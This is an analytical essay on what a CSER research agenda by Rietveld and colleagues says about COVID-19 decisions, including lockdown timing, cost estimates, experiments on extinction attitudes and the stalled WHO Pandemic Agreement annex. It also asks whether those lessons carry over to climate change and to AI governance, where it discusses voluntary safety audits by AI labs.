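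Other models also suggest that delay led to tens of thousands of deaths. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) left out most of the biology and estimated how fast confirmed cases grew before the measures, under voluntary distancing and under lockdown. They then modelled starting both sets of measures a week earlier, and found about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Cases were growing by about 21 per cent a day at first, which multiplies them by 3.8 in a week, so removing a week of that growth leaves about a quarter of the cases. Arnold and colleagues cite two other estimates, of 28,000 and 30,000 deaths. The agreement supports the rough size of the effect but is weaker evidence of its cause, since such estimates assume that the measures caused the slowdown that followed them.

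The agenda was also meant to count more than deaths from COVID-19. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, calculated that for each year of life saved, British measures cost more than ten times the £30,000 that the health service normally accepts for a new medicine. They assumed that the measures cost £1 trillion and saved 300,000 people, who each gained ten years of life. The result is probably too high, because it attributes the whole £1 trillion to the measures, and they accept that a pandemic would have done some of the damage under any policy. Still, a decision that looks best on a count of COVID-19 deaths may look worse once one includes lost schooling and poverty.

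Early action may be an exception, because it could have reduced both kinds of harm. In the simulations by Arnold and colleagues, starting a week earlier cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

### Results since the agenda

The CSER project appears to have published no results since the agenda. Its web page lists none, and the five authors have published no final list of inflection points or counterfactual estimate. Epidemiologists and statisticians with no stated connection to the project did the work on England's first lockdown, and some of it appeared before the agenda. The larger claim, that governments lost a real chance to contain the virus worldwide in January and February 2020, is still the preliminary judgement that Rietveld and colleagues published in 2022.

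## What carries over from the pandemic to climate change and AI

Rietveld and his co-authors wanted the COVID-19 project to help with other catastrophes too, including extreme climate change, radical loss of biodiversity and extreme risks from new technologies. They end each of their four clusters by asking what it can teach about such risks, but leave the question open because they think researchers must first understand what happened in the pandemic. Their claim that lessons will carry over is therefore an expectation, which they support with some reasons.

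### Which lessons should transfer

Some lessons apply only to similar viruses. Knowing how the coronavirus spreads, or how well masks and distancing slow it, is of little use against climate change or rapid AI development. Rietveld and colleagues also accept that the comparison is limited because the pandemic unfolded much faster than climate change.

They expect the transferable lessons to be mainly about governance, communication and preparedness. Even a lesson that looks specific to COVID-19 may also apply more widely. For example, the way a government designed and introduced a policy as sweeping as a lockdown might be worth studying for other emergencies, even though a lockdown does nothing about rising seas.

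In CSER's 2021 interview Rietveld went further and called governance lessons "almost by definition transferable". This is true of the broadest lessons, but they are also the least useful. "Act early" applies to nearly every danger, and few governments would dispute it. Officials need more detail to act on a lesson, and that detail ties it to the original case. In March 2020 a week's delay did great harm because infections were growing fast, and ministers could see within weeks whether a measure worked. A government that cuts emissions doesn't get feedback that quickly and has to sustain the policy through several elections.

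The lesson about following up on exercises probably transfers better. A government that finds a gap in its defences has to give someone the money and the duty to close it, whether the threat is a flood or a virus.

### Failure where the world was best prepared

Rietveld and colleagues also see the pandemic as a warning about other risks. They write that the world is unusually well prepared for pandemics compared with other possible global catastrophes, "at least in principle". National and international organisations already monitor outbreaks, and medical research has established systems for funding and carrying it out. In their view, far more money, knowledge and infrastructure exist for dealing with pandemics than for environmental protection or asteroid deflection. CSER's project page makes a similar comparison with emerging technologies, where knowledge and governance are much less mature.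 If governments failed to handle the risk they were best equipped for, they will probably do worse with the others.

The comparison comes without figures, and it is doubtful for climate change, which has had its own UN convention since 1992. The inference also depends on why governments failed in the pandemic. They could neglect warnings and let stockpiles shrink with any risk, but some of the difficulty came from the virus itself, which spread fast and often without symptoms. A slower danger leaves more time to correct mistakes, and deflecting an asteroid would take action by a few space agencies, not changes in how billions of people live. The warning is most convincing for dangers that develop quickly and have weak institutions to manage them.

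*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) offers some independent support. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people working on AI or biotechnology governance in governments, international bodies, civil society and companies. Most doubted that existing arrangements were adequate, and several thought that governance improved only after a disaster. One interviewee who had written AI policy did not know what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. The same doubts came up for both technologies, which Nathan and Hyams take as a reason to treat the governance of catastrophic risk as a single problem. Rietveld and his co-authors assume something similar. But Nathan and Hyams's sample was small and came from trusted contacts and referrals, and AI policy has changed a great deal since 2020.

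### Rietveld on climate, nature and AI

In the CSER interview, Rietveld chose climate change when asked about the main challenges facing humanity. He said his concern about extreme risks was mostly about the climate and biodiversity, because a stable climate and rich ecosystems make civilisation possible. He wanted leaders to cut emissions faster, include their societies in the plans and have their countries lead by example. He was encouraged that more states were moving from talk to implementation, the same step he had looked for in the EU's treatment of R2P.

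He also said people have a "deep responsibility" to restore nature, for instance by protecting species and replanting forests. He called a better balance between human activity and nature the key to dealing with climate change, biodiversity loss and pandemics. He did not explain the link to pandemics, but he may have been thinking of diseases that reach people when they disturb animal habitats. Research under the COVID-19 agenda would not test this idea, because the agenda's clusters start with preparing for an outbreak and do not cover how to make outbreaks rarer.

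Rietveld's only comment on future generations was that he wanted to find ways to protect them, along with people alive now, against pandemics. He did not discuss how much the interests of people in the distant future should count.

He says even less about AI. He gives "the safe governance of AI" as an example of another area that governance lessons should inform, but doesn't discuss how dangerous AI is or what rules it needs. In the agenda, Rietveld and colleagues mention AI by name only once, as a challenge for which lessons about masks and distancing have little relevance.

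A recent case, not Rietveld's own example, can illustrate what a governance lesson for AI might look like. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met White House officials and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

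An audit, like Britain's pandemic exercises, could achieve little unless someone has to fix the problems it finds by a set date and outsiders can check that they were fixed. The parallel is loose, because an exercise rehearses a future crisis while an audit examines what a company is doing now. Audits also have their own problem, since a company that hires its auditor can usually replace it.

### How people responded

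The agenda includes several observations about human behaviour but no theory to explain them. One is that exercises felt unreal. Dutch health workers who took part in the 2019 influenza exercise later said it was nothing like the pandemic. One of them remarked that a crisis exercise has no "face", whereas in the real crisis they saw exhausted colleagues and patients who were short of breath.

Planning for influenza may also have shaped what officials expected. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, many European countries revised their plans, and some of the new plans advised against measures that later became normal, such as masks and border closures. Rietveld and colleagues suggest that officials trained on influenza may have been unready for a coronavirus. That is plausible, but officials may also have followed the plans simply because they were official, whatever they expected. Interviews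 or minutes from early 2020 would help distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters because new training would not help much if the written plans were the problem.

The authors also discuss why people obeyed the rules less as the pandemic went on. They report some evidence that compliance rose and fell with fear. People followed the rules when the virus was new and frightening, then followed them less as they grew used to it. The authors cite one study and cautiously describe the link as a correlation. Over the same months, money ran short, mask-wearing became a partisan issue in the United States, and many people without sick pay could not afford to stay at home. These pressures may have mattered more than fear.

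If fear does matter, climate policy is harder than pandemic policy was, because it needs people's cooperation for decades. Frightening them more would help little if the effect wears off within months.

### Experiments on extinction and future generations

Psychologists have instead studied how people judge catastrophes and future generations when they read about them in experiments. An early study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), had 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. In the main experiment, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

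The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the original version of this comparison. People who count mainly the immediate deaths will choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many, while those who care more about humanity's lost future will choose the second, because only extinction rules out recovery. The researchers described choosing the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

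They also randomly varied the wording. One group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and another read that this future would be far better than the present. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

| Sample | No extra information | Reminder of long-term consequences | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
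| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |

Without prompting, most people did not treat extinction as a special kind of loss. The share who did rose to 44 per cent in the British sample when the victims were zebras, and Schubert and colleagues concluded that sympathy for human victims makes people focus on the immediate deaths. These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, who made up about a sixth of the British group given no extra information. The pattern holds when they are counted, with the reminder doubling the British share and the very good future more than tripling it.

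In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested whether such attitudes can change, using three studies with 8,775 participants in total. Some participants imagined leading a committee that protects future generations, and others worked through a thought experiment about preventing harm to people far in the future. Both exercises increased the moral concern participants expressed for future generations. The thought experiment had the same effect in a replication across five countries. When participants had a fixed amount of concern to distribute, they gave more to future people and less to members of their own groups.

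In the first study, the comparison group read nothing before answering, so part of the effect may come from participants giving the answer that seemed expected. The studies also measured stated concern, which may not last or lead anyone to make a real sacrifice.

Such experiments measure how individuals value outcomes and use random assignment to identify what changes their answers. Rietveld's work does neither, and his findings about organisations would be compatible with almost any public opinion about extinction. The experiments cannot explain why a ministry ignored a warning.

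The two kinds of research could still inform each other. In a smaller survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78 per cent thought human extinction would be bad. On average, respondents also considered funding to prevent it somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as health care. If they meant it, public indifference is not the main reason governments spend so little on these risks, and institutions are a more likely explanation. But respondents didn't have to give anything up when they answered, and they might object to a cut in health spending.

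### The Pandemic Agreement and the hope for lasting change

Rietveld and colleagues hoped that the pandemic would produce "lasting and effective policy and cultural change", and warned that chances to change attitudes to global catastrophes are rare. The clearest international test of that hope is the Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025. They reached agreement only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex is meant to make countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data quickly, and to give them access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines.

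The agreement has no legal force without the annex. According to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, countries can sign the agreement only once the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. The agreement is therefore in limbo, but it has not been signed, contrary to the headline of NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).

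The dispute is largely about trust. Poorer countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines and want guaranteed access to products before they hand over data. Some want a closed database whose users must first sign a contract with WHO. Wealthier countries have accepted that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they argue that conditions on the data would slow research when speed matters most. They can point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome and vaccine developers could start work almost at once. One compromise would leave the data open and require companies to sign a contract before they sell a product. A critic quoted by NPR says poorer countries would have lost their bargaining power by then. The United States has left WHO and is making its own deals with individual countries. Some of these deals exchange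 pathogen data for health aid.

Governments had planned to consider the annex in May 2026. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, but the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits after the latest round in November 2026, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds should follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that world leaders at the UN General Assembly have also issued a declaration calling for the talks to be concluded.

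So far the agreement gives only modest reason to hope for lasting change. Governments negotiated a text, which they might never have done without the pandemic, and the latest talks seem to have gone better than earlier ones. But almost seven years after the outbreak, the agreement still binds no one. Some policymakers Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that only a disaster would bring better governance, but even a pandemic that killed millions has not yet been enough. That is a poor sign for climate change and AI, since a pandemic should do more to change the rules for pandemics than for anything else. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the 60 ratifications will take time.
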